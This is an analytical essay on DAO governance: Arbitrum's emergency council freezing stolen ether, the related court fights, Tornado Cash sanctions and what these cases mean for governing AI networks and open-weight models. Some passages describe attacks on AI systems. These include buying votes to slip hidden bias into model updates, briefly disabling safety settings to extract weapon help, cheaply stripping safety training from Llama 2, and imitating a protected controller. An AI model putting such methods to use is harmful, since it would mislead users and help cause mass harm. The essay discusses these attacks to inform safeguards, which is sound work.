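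Delays and snapshots have made the cheapest attack much harder, but a patient buyer can still win control of many DAOs. The best-protected DAOs usually depend on a small group that can overrule the voters. This arrangement may be sensible, but it is not control by the token holders alone.

### The equivalent prize in an AI network

An attacker who takes over a lending project can steal its treasury, but control of an AI network might bring more than money, depending on what the network's votes decide.

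If the network kept its model private, someone might buy a voting majority to get a copy. Suppose a network has issued 100 million tokens at $5 each, and only five million are usually used to vote. Buying enough to outvote them might cost about $25 million. If the token then lost half its value, the buyer would lose $12.5 million but have a model that might have taken $100 million to build. Compound could cancel its grant before any tokens moved, but no later vote could ensure that every copy of a model's weights was deleted.

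Control of updates could be worth even more to somebody who wanted the secret influence over users that worries Polosukhin. A small change might favour a company's products or a government's account of events. The attacker would have no reason to crash the token, and might want the network to prosper so that more people used the altered model. Voters would have to rely on tests that might miss the change, because nobody can find a hidden preference by reading the billions of numbers in a new version of a model. Beanstalk's members, by contrast, could have discovered what the supposed donation to Ukraine did by reading its code.

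Safety settings are a different kind of target because an attacker might need to control them only briefly. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could remove a restriction, get the answers and let the community restore it the next day. Such a person would hardly care about the token's price. The usual argument for token voting, that people with money at stake will protect the system, assumes that voters care mainly about that money. That assumption would be just as weak for a government that wanted to disable a rival's AI network and was willing to lose everything it spent on tokens.

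Designers can reduce these prizes by limiting what a vote can do. Attackers cannot steal secret weights from a network that has already published them, and they can gain little except money from one whose votes only distribute rewards. Feichtinger and colleagues recommend similar limits for DAOs, such as a cap on how much of the treasury any one proposal can spend. But somebody still has to approve updates and choose the safety settings. If token holders cannot, the developers, a council or some other group must, and whether the community controls the network then depends on how that group gets its power and who can remove it.

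## Arbitrum in 2026: an emergency council, a token vote and a court

Arbitrum is a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, vote on changes to the blockchain. They also elect a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can replace the blockchain's core software without a vote by token holders. In April 2026 the council used this power to take about $71 million in stolen ether from a thief. Token holders then had to decide where the money should go, and before they had finished, creditors of North Korea claimed it through a New York court.

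| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April | A thief takes about $292 million through Kelp DAO's bridge |
| 20 April | The Security Council moves 30,766 ether out of the thief's reach |
| 25 April | Aave Labs and four other projects ask token holders to release the ether to the victims |
| 1 May | Lawyers for the creditors serve a restraining notice on Arbitrum's forum |
| 7 May | An advisory vote ends with 90.96 per cent in favour of release |
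| 8 May | The court allows a binding vote but keeps the ether under restraint |
| 11 May | Aave Labs publishes an amended proposal that follows the court's order |
| 29–30 October | Thieves rob the exchange Binance, and the council uses the same power again |
| 2 December | A binding vote on returning Binance's money reaches its quorum |

### The Kelp DAO theft

Kelp DAO issues a token called rsETH to people who deposit ether with it. A bridge lets them use the token on other blockchains by locking rsETH on Ethereum and issuing the same number of copies elsewhere. When somebody destroys copies, the bridge releases the originals. On 18 April it released 116,500 rsETH although nobody had destroyed any copies, which left 40,373 rsETH in the bridge to back claims on 152,577.

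The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages from other blockchains were genuine. LayerZero, whose messaging system Kelp used, criticized Kelp for this, and Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). LayerZero's early findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

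The thief used most of the rsETH as collateral at Aave, the large lending project. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the proposal to release the frozen ether, lists 89,567 rsETH deposited there and loans of more than 83,000 tokens, nearly all of them a form of ether. The thief had no reason to repay the loans, which left Aave with collateral that was no longer fully backed. Estimates of Aave's bad debt start at about $190 million, and The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* puts it at up to $230 million.

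Some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum, where the council seized them more than two days after the theft. The seizure must have happened at 11:26 pm Eastern on 20 April, not 21 April as the council's post, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), says, because The Block had reported the freeze by 12:26 am on the 21st. The post probably gives the time in New York but the date in London. MyToken's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that nine members voted in favour, which was the minimum needed for approval. Arbitrum said law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity.

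### A power over every account

A blockchain normally moves coins only when their owner signs with a secret key. The council didn't have the thief's key, so it used a contract called the Inbox, through which Arbitrum also accepts transactions from Ethereum. The Inbox records who sent each transaction. The council replaced it with a version that let the council name any sender, sent a transfer in the thief's name, and restored the original. All this happened within one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the altered version. The ether went to an address, and only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could move it from there.

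The council could use this method on any account, including one that belongs to an exchange, a political dissident or one of its own critics, and a careful owner would have no defense. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), the method even invalidates transactions that the owner has signed in advance. Because the council can replace core software, nine people could in principle not only move coins but change any rule that Arbitrum's users rely on.

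Most of those who replied to the council's post thanked it, but several asked for published criteria for when the council may act, a list of who may ask it to act, safeguards against abuse, and a full report after each use of its power, including how long the council took. One thought the council's intentions had been honest but that "governance shouldn't rely on luck". Another asked what would have to happen before Arbitrum gave up that power.

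Madhwal and colleagues propose judging such bodies by how tightly their rules constrain them. By that standard, the council had a lot of freedom. Arbitrum's constitution allows emergency actions only in security emergencies, but commenters could find no criteria for applying this to a theft from another project. The freeze also had no end date, so the ether would stay frozen if token holders rejected every proposal to release it.

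If the council froze an innocent person's coins and did not reverse itself, that person would need a sponsor with a million delegated ARB to start a binding vote, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). At least 150 million votes would have to count towards the quorum, and the whole process would take about seven weeks. Token holders can elect a different council, but that would not return the frozen coins.

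The council also does work that is much easier to defend. In May the Arbitrum Foundation, a body that supports the network, told the council about a flaw in the contracts that carry out token holders' decisions. The council reviewed the problem and installed a repair about 66 hours later, as it explained in another post titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). An ordinary vote would have shown the flaw to attackers weeks before the repair took effect.

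### Two days to freeze, seven weeks to release

Aave Labs, the company that develops much of Aave's software, asked for the ether on behalf of a recovery fund called DeFi United. Its proposal had to go through Arbitrum's longest procedure.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 days |
| Advisory vote on Snapshot | 7 days |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 days |
| Binding vote | 14 to 16 days |
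| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days |
| Sending the decision to Ethereum | At least 7 days |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days |
| Total | About 49 days |

An emergency action skips the waiting periods after the vote, so the users most exposed to the council's power have no time to leave. The delay before the release gave users little protection, because returning stolen ether threatened none of them. The delay was also expensive for people who had borrowed from Aave. Entropy Advisors, a delegate, pointed out that some of these borrowers could not close their loans and were paying interest every day.

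Several people asked whether Arbitrum could go faster. One council member, writing only as a delegate, replied that shortening the discussion would still leave a wait of at least 35 days. The council could end the wait with another emergency action, but the member strongly opposed this because slow repayment was not a security emergency and treating it as one would set "a very bad precedent". The member suggested that DeFi United borrow the same amount of ether and repay the loan when the frozen ether arrived. By 11 May, Aave Labs expected to borrow replacement funds this way.

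That is good evidence of restraint, since the council could have released the money in one transaction and doing so would have been popular. But the restraint came from how one member read the constitution, and the software would not have stopped nine other members who read it differently.

Delegates also had to decide who should get the money. One argued that Arbitrum's users should be repaid in full before anyone else, because Arbitrum's council had saved the ether and users of other blockchains had no one to do the same for them. The council member disagreed, noting that the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum and that donors to DeFi United had not reserved their donations for particular groups. Aave Labs declined to rank the victims and said the fund would cover the whole shortfall. DeFi United had secured over $300 million by 30 April, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain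 interventions, and the private key*, so the disagreement mattered less.

The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that 182.2 million votes supported release in the advisory vote and about 9 per cent of the participating voting power abstained. Almost nobody voted against. Turnout was about 200 million votes out of roughly ten billion ARB, or 2 per cent of the supply. That is less than half the turnout in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

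### Whether Aave was too slow

In a reply to the council's post, Robby Greenfield contrasted Arbitrum's quick council with Aave, where he thought governance had been too slow to change its lending rules before the damage spread. He said about $8 billion in deposits was exposed but did not say when Aave acted.

He is right that a vote could not have prevented the loss, which occurred once the thief had borrowed ether against bad collateral. That takes minutes. Arbitrum's council also acted too late to prevent it, more than two days after the theft. The useful protection against this kind of loss is an automatic limit, such as a cap on how much of one token Aave will accept as collateral or a circuit breaker that suspends lending when the tokens a bridge has issued no longer match the assets it holds.

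Greenfield's comparison is also uneven because it compares Aave's voters with Arbitrum's council. Aave has guardians who can freeze a market without a vote, and by late April its markets in rsETH and wrapped ether were frozen on five blockchains. When token holders had to decide, Aave was faster than Arbitrum. On 6 May, 18 days after the theft, it liquidated the thief's positions under a plan its voters had approved. Arbitrum could not have released the funds before mid-June, even without a lawsuit.

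### The creditors' claim

On 1 May Charles Gerstein, a lawyer, posted a message addressed to Arbitrum DAO on Arbitrum's forum. A federal court in New York had authorized him to serve a restraining notice there, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. The notice forbade the DAO to move the ether and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court.

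Gerstein represented people who had won three US judgments against North Korea between 2010 and 2016, totaling about $877 million before interest. According to Unchained's summary, his clients argued that Lazarus had stolen the ether for North Korea, and that US law lets victims of terrorism collect unpaid judgments from the property of the states responsible.

Aave LLC, a US company in the Aave group, asked the court to cancel the notice. It argued that stealing something doesn't make the thief its owner, and that nobody had proved Lazarus was responsible. Both sides represented people who had suffered losses. If the creditors won, Kelp's depositors would in effect pay part of North Korea's debt.

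The council's freeze had made this claim possible. Such a notice binds an outsider only if the outsider owes the debtor money or holds property in which the debtor has an interest. While the thief controlled the ether, the creditors had nobody to serve. After the freeze, only Arbitrum's governance could move the ether, so the creditors could argue that Arbitrum DAO was holding it.

On 8 May the judge adopted a temporary solution that Aave LLC had proposed. Token holders could vote to send the ether to Aave LLC, and the restraint would still apply to it there. People who voted or helped with the transfer would not violate the notice. The judge had still not decided whether the depositors or the creditors should get the ether.

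The original plan was to send the ether to a multisig that needed signatures from three of four organizations. In the amended proposal of 11 May, Aave Labs replaced this with a wallet controlled by Aave LLC alone. The order made the arrangement less decentralized but more accountable, because a court needs someone it can punish if the money disappears, and a company with lawyers and a US address is far easier to punish than several thousand token holders.

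### Who is liable for a DAO's actions

According to ForkLog, the case treated Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership. Under US law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership and have never met. Each partner can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts.

Suppose a court ordered a DAO to pay $71 million and its treasury could cover only $1 million. If its voters were legally partners and the creditors could identify only one of them, the creditors could pursue that person for the remaining $70 million. That voter could ask the other partners to contribute, but would first have to find them.

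US courts have gone some way towards this result. When the derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO, a federal judge in California let it serve the lawsuit through the project's help chat and forum. The judge also accepted that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, meaning a group that acts together without forming a company. Nobody came to court to defend Ooki, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the project's website shut down. The judgment was against the DAO and didn't order individual voters to pay.

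The 2024 ruling on Lido DAO, which runs a service for staking ether, comes closer to holding individual members liable. An investor who had lost money on Lido's token sued the DAO and four investment firms that held the token. The judge refused to dismiss the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the investor had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership and that these firms helped run it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe enough involvement. At this early stage, the judge assumed the investor's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone was a partner.

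Arbitrum's token holders could argue that they are maintaining a public network, not sharing in the profits of a business. The argument is reasonable, but few people would want to test it in court. The Lido ruling also gives holders an unfortunate incentive to stay passive, because those who read proposals and vote are more exposed to liability than those who do nothing.

One delegate in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion, for example, abstained because of the legal risk and would not promise to support the binding vote until somebody had resolved it. Abstentions count towards the quorum on Arbitrum, so a delegate who wanted no part in the decision had to skip the vote entirely.

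Aave Labs had offered the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which built Arbitrum, unlimited protection against legal claims. It did not offer this to delegates, who had to rely on an insurance scheme with a total limit of $10 million. Several delegates complained that the people with the best legal cover were getting more of it. The order of 8 May protected voters from contempt of court but not from every lawsuit. In *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*, Bankless doubted that Aave Labs could pay if the case went badly.

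Legislators can reduce this risk. Since 2024, Wyoming has let DAOs with at least 100 members organize as nonprofit associations, whose members are not liable for the group's debts merely because they belong to it or vote. But an injured outsider can then collect only from the DAO's own assets.

### The Binance theft

Aave Labs had described the release of the Kelp ether as a "one-time measure", but six months later the council used the same method. On 29 October thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, and by the next day the council had moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of their reach.

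The funds Arbitrum froze were worth roughly $31 million. The analysis firm Elliptic estimated that about 44 per cent of the stolen money, or $2.8 billion, had been frozen by early November, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Tether and Circle, companies that issue tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, had started blocking balances within an hour. Arbitrum froze only about 1 per cent of the total, so companies that don't need a token vote froze nearly all of the money.

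Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders for the money on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported 160.6 million votes in favour by 2 December, two days before voting closed. The quorum was 150 million, the minimum under Arbitrum's rules. Above that minimum, the quorum is half of all delegated tokens, so holders had delegated at most 300 million, about 3 per cent of the supply.

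A court was involved this time too. According to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*, Binance had obtained the worldwide order from a court in Abu Dhabi. On 1 December a judge there approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen funds to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) names the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected. If the vote passed, the transfer could happen from 22 December, well before the deadline.

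The court and the voters seemed to want the same thing, but they might not always. The Foundation cannot move the money itself, so it could not obey a court if token holders refused. A judge might then order the council's members to act, because nine of them together can move the money. Courts, governments and criminals can all pressure this small group because it has the power to rescue victims.

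### Sui's validators and the Cetus theft

Sui, another blockchain, handled a similar theft in 2025 without a separate council. On 22 May a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on Sui, and moved around $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators agreed to ignore transactions from the thief's accounts, which trapped about $162 million.

The validators then voted on a software change that would move the money without the thief's signature. Each validator's voting power was proportional to the coins staked with it, and by 29 May validators with about 91 per cent of the stake had voted in favour. The money went to a multisig wallet shared by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm.

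Sui did in a week what takes seven weeks on Arbitrum, and more than a hundred validators took part instead of nine council members. But the same validators froze the money and voted on it, so the vote was much less independent than Arbitrum's. Stakers who objected could move their coins to another validator, although few would manage that in two days of voting. Users with no staked coins had no say, and they learned that Sui's validators could take coins from any account if enough of them agreed.

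### Fast action and later consent

Arbitrum's supporters can describe the Kelp case as a sensible division of labour. The council did the one thing that could not wait, explained publicly how it had done it, and let token holders decide who should get the money. It acted faster than the few developers who improvised Ethereum's 2016 rescue over 33 days, and it followed a known procedure. Its members had been elected, and at least one of them argued against using the power a second time.

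On the other reading, nine people stopped the thief, with information from law enforcement, and the token holders' later approval doesn't make the rescue decentralized. The token holders did not vote on whether the freeze was justified. Some council members were also delegates, so they could vote on what should happen to the money they had frozen.

The second reading better explains who stopped the harm, but it understates the purpose of the vote. The vote kept nine people from deciding who would receive $71 million, and it forced the claimants to answer questions in public about their plans for the money. The vote does limit the council, but only narrowly, because it depends on the council choosing to send frozen money to an address that voters control.

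Neither theft was a hard test of Arbitrum's system, because almost everyone wanted the thieves to lose. Steem's witnesses used a comparable power against a buyer with a serious claim to his coins, and the chain split. There would be stronger evidence for Arbitrum's system if token holders rejected something the council had done, or removed members for it, and the council accepted the decision.

Emergency powers also have drawbacks when nobody uses them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) estimates that technical attacks caused about $10 billion in losses that such powers might have reduced. But it notes that the powers also give attackers another target and may make a system less valuable to people who wanted one that nobody could override.

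An AI network would face the same choice. Its members could give a small group the power to suspend a harmful model within minutes, much as the team behind the AI network Bittensor halted its blockchain after a theft in 2024. If that group could also replace the model, as Arbitrum's council can replace the Inbox, it could change the answers every user received. A power that only suspended the model and lapsed after a few days unless members renewed it would be much safer to grant. It would still reach only the copies the network ran, just as Arbitrum's council recovered only about a quarter of what the thief took from Kelp because the rest was not on Arbitrum.

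## Tornado Cash and open-weight AI models: systems that cannot be recalled

Tornado Cash is a privacy service on Ethereum, and not even the people who wrote its main contracts can stop or change them. Anyone can look up every payment an Ethereum account has made, so a person who pays a friend from their main account also shows the friend their balance and past spending. Tornado Cash pools many people's deposits so that an observer can't tell whose money a later withdrawal came from.

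Tornado Cash's developers launched the service in 2019 and gave up their power over its pools in May 2020. After that, they could not freeze deposits, turn away customers or correct mistakes. Arbitrum's council could take ether back from a thief, but Tornado Cash had no body that could recover stolen money sent to its pools.

### What the token vote could change

Tornado Cash also has a token, TORN, and a DAO. Because the pools could not be changed, token holders could vote only on other parts of the system, such as the treasury, the rules for operators who relayed withdrawals for a fee, and the website's software.

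On 20 May 2023 an attacker took control of this vote with a proposal that looked like a copy of an earlier one. After token holders approved it, the attacker erased the approved contract and put different code at the same address. The DAO's system then ran the new code as if voters had approved it, giving the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 held by everyone else. Voters who read the original code could have detected the attack only by noticing that its author could replace it later.

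The attacker took TORN that holders had locked up to vote, but could not take the far more valuable ether in the pools. The DAO regained control of voting six days later because the attacker had proposed giving it back, and nobody else had enough votes to pass such a proposal.

A vote could still harm users even though the contracts could not be changed. In February 2024, community members found that an earlier proposal had secretly added code to some versions of the website that sent users' secret withdrawal codes to an outside server. Anyone with a withdrawal code can withdraw the deposit.

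Because the pools could not be changed, there was much less to gain from capturing the vote, as one would expect from Ehrsam's argument for minimal governance. For the same reason, no majority could make the pools refuse stolen money.

### Sanctions on code that nobody owns

In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the sanctions covered the website and a list of blockchain addresses, and barred Americans from any dealings with the service. Roughly $7 billion had ever passed through Tornado Cash, and Treasury counted all of it as laundered. Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion to crime, which is still a large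 share.

The pools kept working after the sanctions, which had more effect on the companies around them. GitHub, where programmers share code, took the project down for several weeks. By late 2022, most new Ethereum blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses, although these transactions usually got into a later block.

Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, with funding from Coinbase. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest, and the users argued that smart contracts nobody could change were not property. They lost in the district court but won in the Fifth Circuit appeals court on 26 November 2024. The Fifth Circuit held that the contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth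 Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The judges acknowledged that criminals might exploit such technology, but said that closing the gap in the law was up to Congress.

On 18 March 2025, Treasury asked the district court to pause the case, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. Three days later, Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. In April a judge entered judgment for the users anyway and barred Treasury from enforcing the 2022 sanctions.

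BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that the court's reasoning would probably not cover the many DAOs that keep some control over their services. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to remove any emergency stop, since doing so may put their code beyond the reach of government sanctions. A legislature that wants builders of risky systems to keep the ability to switch them off would have to write the law differently.

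### The case against the developers

The government could still prosecute people, and in August 2023 US prosecutors charged two of the founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm's lawyers argued that he could not control who used the pools. Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders still controlled, especially the website, and on the money they made from TORN while knowing criminals were using the service.

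In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges, so prosecutors could try him again on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In 2024 a Dutch court had convicted the third founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed.

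These cases partly answer the question of accountability. Courts can punish the developers of a system that nobody controls, but a conviction doesn't return anyone's money or change the system. It may deter other developers or lead them to stay anonymous.

### The defenders' case

The case for Tornado Cash starts with how little privacy a public blockchain allows. An employer who pays a salary in ether can see what the employee does with it. Shops can see how much their customers own, and so can potential kidnappers. After the sanctions, Buterin said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine, partly to protect the recipients. In October 2025, the Ethereum Foundation set up a 47-person team to work on privacy, which it called "essential for dignity, security, and digital trust", according to DL News. Users of Tornado Cash were asking for the kind of privacy most people already expect from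 their bank.

Defenders also argue that people should be free to publish code. A US appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech because it is a way of exchanging ideas. A programmer who publishes a tool usually can't know who will use it, and if authors were held responsible for what every later user did, few people would publish encryption software. Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) reports the objection that sanctioning a contract no one controls sets a dangerous precedent. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime.

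The strongest reason for developers to give up control of a system permanently is that nobody can then force them to use that control. If they could block one customer, a government could order them to block others, such as opposition groups, and users would have only the developers' word that they would refuse.

These are good arguments for financial privacy and open publication, but they don't show that a privacy service has to accept everyone. In 2023 Buterin and four co-authors described Privacy Pools, a design that lets users prove their money did not come from a list of known thefts, without revealing which deposit was theirs. Someone has to compile the list, so the design gives up some neutrality. Token holders could not have added such a check to Tornado Cash's existing pools, even by unanimous vote.

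### A flaw that nobody can repair

On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, a piece of mathematics underlying many privacy applications, was no longer secure against ordinary computers. This was another problem that nobody could fix for Tornado Cash users. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the blockchain itself and normal wallets were safe.

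Tornado Cash uses this mathematics to check that a person withdrawing money owns one of the deposits, without learning which one. One of the researchers, Justin Drake, said that a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) gives the amount at risk as about 306,000 ether, or $444 million. No one had reported an attack, but Drake thought well-funded attackers could carry one out.

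Some of the other affected applications can be repaired by a vote. For Tornado Cash, the Foundation could only ask people to withdraw over the coming weeks, and users withdrew about 5,150 ether in the first three hours. The freedom to leave worked as intended for anyone who saw the warning, but someone who is ill, in prison or not reading the news has no protection, because nobody can pause the pools on their behalf. Arbitrum's council, by contrast, could repair the flaw it learned of in May without asking users to do anything.

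### What happens when somebody copies a model

Like the makers of Tornado Cash, the makers of a published AI model can't take it back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model. About a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete those on people's own computers.

In other ways, an open-weight model is harder to recall than Tornado Cash, because its copies don't depend on a shared record that could be changed. Tornado Cash exists on Ethereum's shared record, so a hard fork could disable it if enough validators and users agreed, as the 2016 fork emptied The DAO. Such a fork would be extremely controversial, and nobody has come close to organizing one.

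| | Reversing a theft on a blockchain | Recalling a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| What has to change | One shared record | Every copy |
| Who has to cooperate | Most validators, exchanges and users | Everyone who has a copy |
| What someone who refuses is left with | Coins on a record that few people may use | A model that works as well as before |
| How people can check that it worked | They read the balances | They can't, because nobody knows how many copies exist |

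If 10,000 people download a dangerous model and 99.9 per cent of them agree to delete it, ten copies remain, and any of their owners can put the model back online. The same level of agreement among 10,000 blockchain users would leave the other ten with an almost worthless currency.

Forking a blockchain produces two records that compete for users. When Steem's community left for Hive, it took much of what made Steem valuable, which limited what Sun could do with his victory. A copied model doesn't depend on other people in this way. If members of an AI network leave with a copy because an attacker has captured the vote, they are free of the attacker, but the attacker still has a working model. If the majority removes a dangerous ability and a minority leaves with the old version, the ability still exists and other people are still at risk from it.

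Tornado Cash also needs many users to hide any one of them. If 100 people have deposited the same amount, a withdrawal could belong to any of them. If sanctions drive 95 of them away, a launderer has only four others to hide among. A government can therefore make Tornado Cash less useful to criminals by deterring other users, but an open-weight model works equally well however few people use it.

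Supporters of open weights can point out that these models also share the benefits of Tornado Cash. People who run a model at home don't have to share their questions with a company. The model's developer can't secretly alter or withdraw their copy, which addresses Polosukhin's worry about manipulation better than any vote would. Outside researchers can examine the model, and a small firm can build on it without fearing that the supplier will change the terms.

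They can also say that a copy does not improve by itself, so defenders with newer models may overtake it, and that some people can't afford the equipment to run the largest models. These limits are real, but they help less against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, since a recipe for a disease still works after a better model comes out. Safeguards built into the weights don't help much either. In 2023, the nonprofit Palisade Research showed that it could strip the safety training from a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200.

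Whether the benefits of permanent availability outweigh the risks therefore depends on what the model can do. Permanent availability is nearly all benefit for a model that helps people write letters. But the defenders' argument that the law should pursue the criminals and leave the tool alone is much weaker for a model that could help a small group kill thousands of people, because a court can't undo an epidemic the way it can order a thief to repay money.

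A community that governs a model should also treat a vote to publish it differently from other votes, because members can later reverse a decision to keep the model private but can't recall the copies once it is published. It would make sense to require a larger majority and a longer delay for publishing than for keeping the model private, and to finish the safety tests first. Timelocks in DAOs give people time to withdraw their money before a decision takes effect, but a delay before publishing a model wouldn't let anyone opt out of its effects.

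### Goertzel's answer: no piece worth copying

Goertzel's scheme to make copying harder, "cryptographic laterality", would spread the most valuable part of the system across so many machines that nobody could steal a useful piece.

He wants to protect the controller, which chooses the next step in a chain of reasoning. Computers follow logical rules easily, but at any moment thousands of steps may be valid and only a few useful. Hyperon would learn to choose by recording which steps had worked. It would combine patterns from biology, finance and other fields into general methods better than any learned from one field alone. Somebody who copied only the biology machines would therefore get a much weaker reasoner.

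A thief could still copy the finished controller, so Goertzel would never store it in one place. He would use secret sharing, which splits information into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined to recover it all.

A simple version uses straight lines. To hide the number 7, choose a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and give each machine a different later point on it. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point is no help, because a line through it could start anywhere.

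| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Hidden starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 10 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| Second secret | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Each machine adds its two numbers | 17 | 22 | 27 | 12 |

The last row shows how the machines can calculate with secrets they don't know. Each adds its own two numbers, and any two of the results are enough to work out that the secrets add up to 12. No machine learns that the secrets were 7 and 5. This is called secure multiparty computation, and more elaborate versions can do any calculation. Goertzel's machines would work out together what the controller recommends next, such as fetching a fact or refusing the task, and would reveal only that recommendation.

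Such calculations are slow, so he would use them only for the controller and leave ordinary reasoning unprotected. The number and type of machines required would depend on the task. A question that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each field, plus independent validators and a governance quorum.

Goertzel states the goal as a mathematical condition with two parts. The network's ability must be far above the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe, and the most an attacker could achieve with everything they can steal or rebuild on a given budget must stay below that level. Nobody knows where that level is, and attackers can achieve more as they get richer or computers get cheaper. The condition also means that the network itself could cause a catastrophe.

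Unlike Tornado Cash, a network built this way can be stopped. If the controller needs 70 of 100 machines, a thief has to corrupt 70 of them. No single operator can stop the network, but any 31 can by refusing to take part. The same 31 could also threaten to stop it unless their demands were met. A lower threshold would make that harder, because more operators would have to refuse, but a thief would then need to corrupt fewer machines.

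### Weaknesses that Goertzel concedes

Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining attack. Someone could train another model on the network's answers to many questions, without stealing any piece of the controller. He suggests limiting the number of questions, watching for suspicious patterns, and continually changing the controller so that imitations soon go out of date. But limits per account don't stop someone with a thousand accounts, and an imitator who wants one dangerous skill doesn't have to keep up with later improvements.

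The second weakness is that one party could secretly control a majority of the machines. If a company runs 70 of the 100, it can operate the controller alone and reassemble it. Goertzel says the scheme needs a reliable system of identity and reputation. DAOs have mostly avoided needing one by counting tokens instead of people. Votes in existing DAOs are concentrated, which is a bad sign for the scheme.

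The network would also be vulnerable to theft early on, before it had accumulated the protected records that make the whole much better than its parts. An early theft might be harmless because a young network would be less capable, unless it became capable of serious harm before its protection was strong enough. No one can yet say which would come first. Even later, Goertzel warns, a single error log that recorded the controller in readable form could undo the whole scheme.

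No working version of Goertzel's design exists. He describes his technical paper as a first attempt and says he has only begun the mathematics, while his colleagues are still debugging the network the design would run on. Secret sharing and multiparty computation are established techniques, so the doubtful part is his claim that a thin layer of control contains most of the dangerous ability. Once the network is built, a fair test would give a well-funded team everything except that layer and measure how much of the network's ability the team could rebuild.

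## Bittensor: who controls an AI network owned through tokens

Goertzel's network is still a design, but Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for AI work, has been running for about five years. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019. Its token, TAO, had a total value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer* (Weiss, 2025). Anyone can join the network and earn TAO, but in late 2026 three keyholders still controlled changes to its software.

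### How the network pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as answering questions, translating or training a model. A subnet's owner writes the rules of the task. Miners do the work, and validators score it. Separate machines, not these validators, add blocks to the chain. People who have TAO but no AI skills can stake it behind a validator and share the earnings.

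*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that 41 per cent of the tokens a subnet paid out originally went to miners, 41 per cent to validators and their backers, and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner. Since October 2026, each owner has chosen the split, within limits. Owners can keep up to 33 per cent and must leave at least 33 per cent for miners, according to *Releases*, Bittensor's list of upgrades.

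A validator could cheat by giving high scores to friends, so a formula called Yuma Consensus caps the scores. Suppose Gita has 45 per cent of the stake in a subnet and secretly owns one of its miners.

| Validator | Stake | Score for Gita's miner | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 45% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hugo | 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Iris | 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

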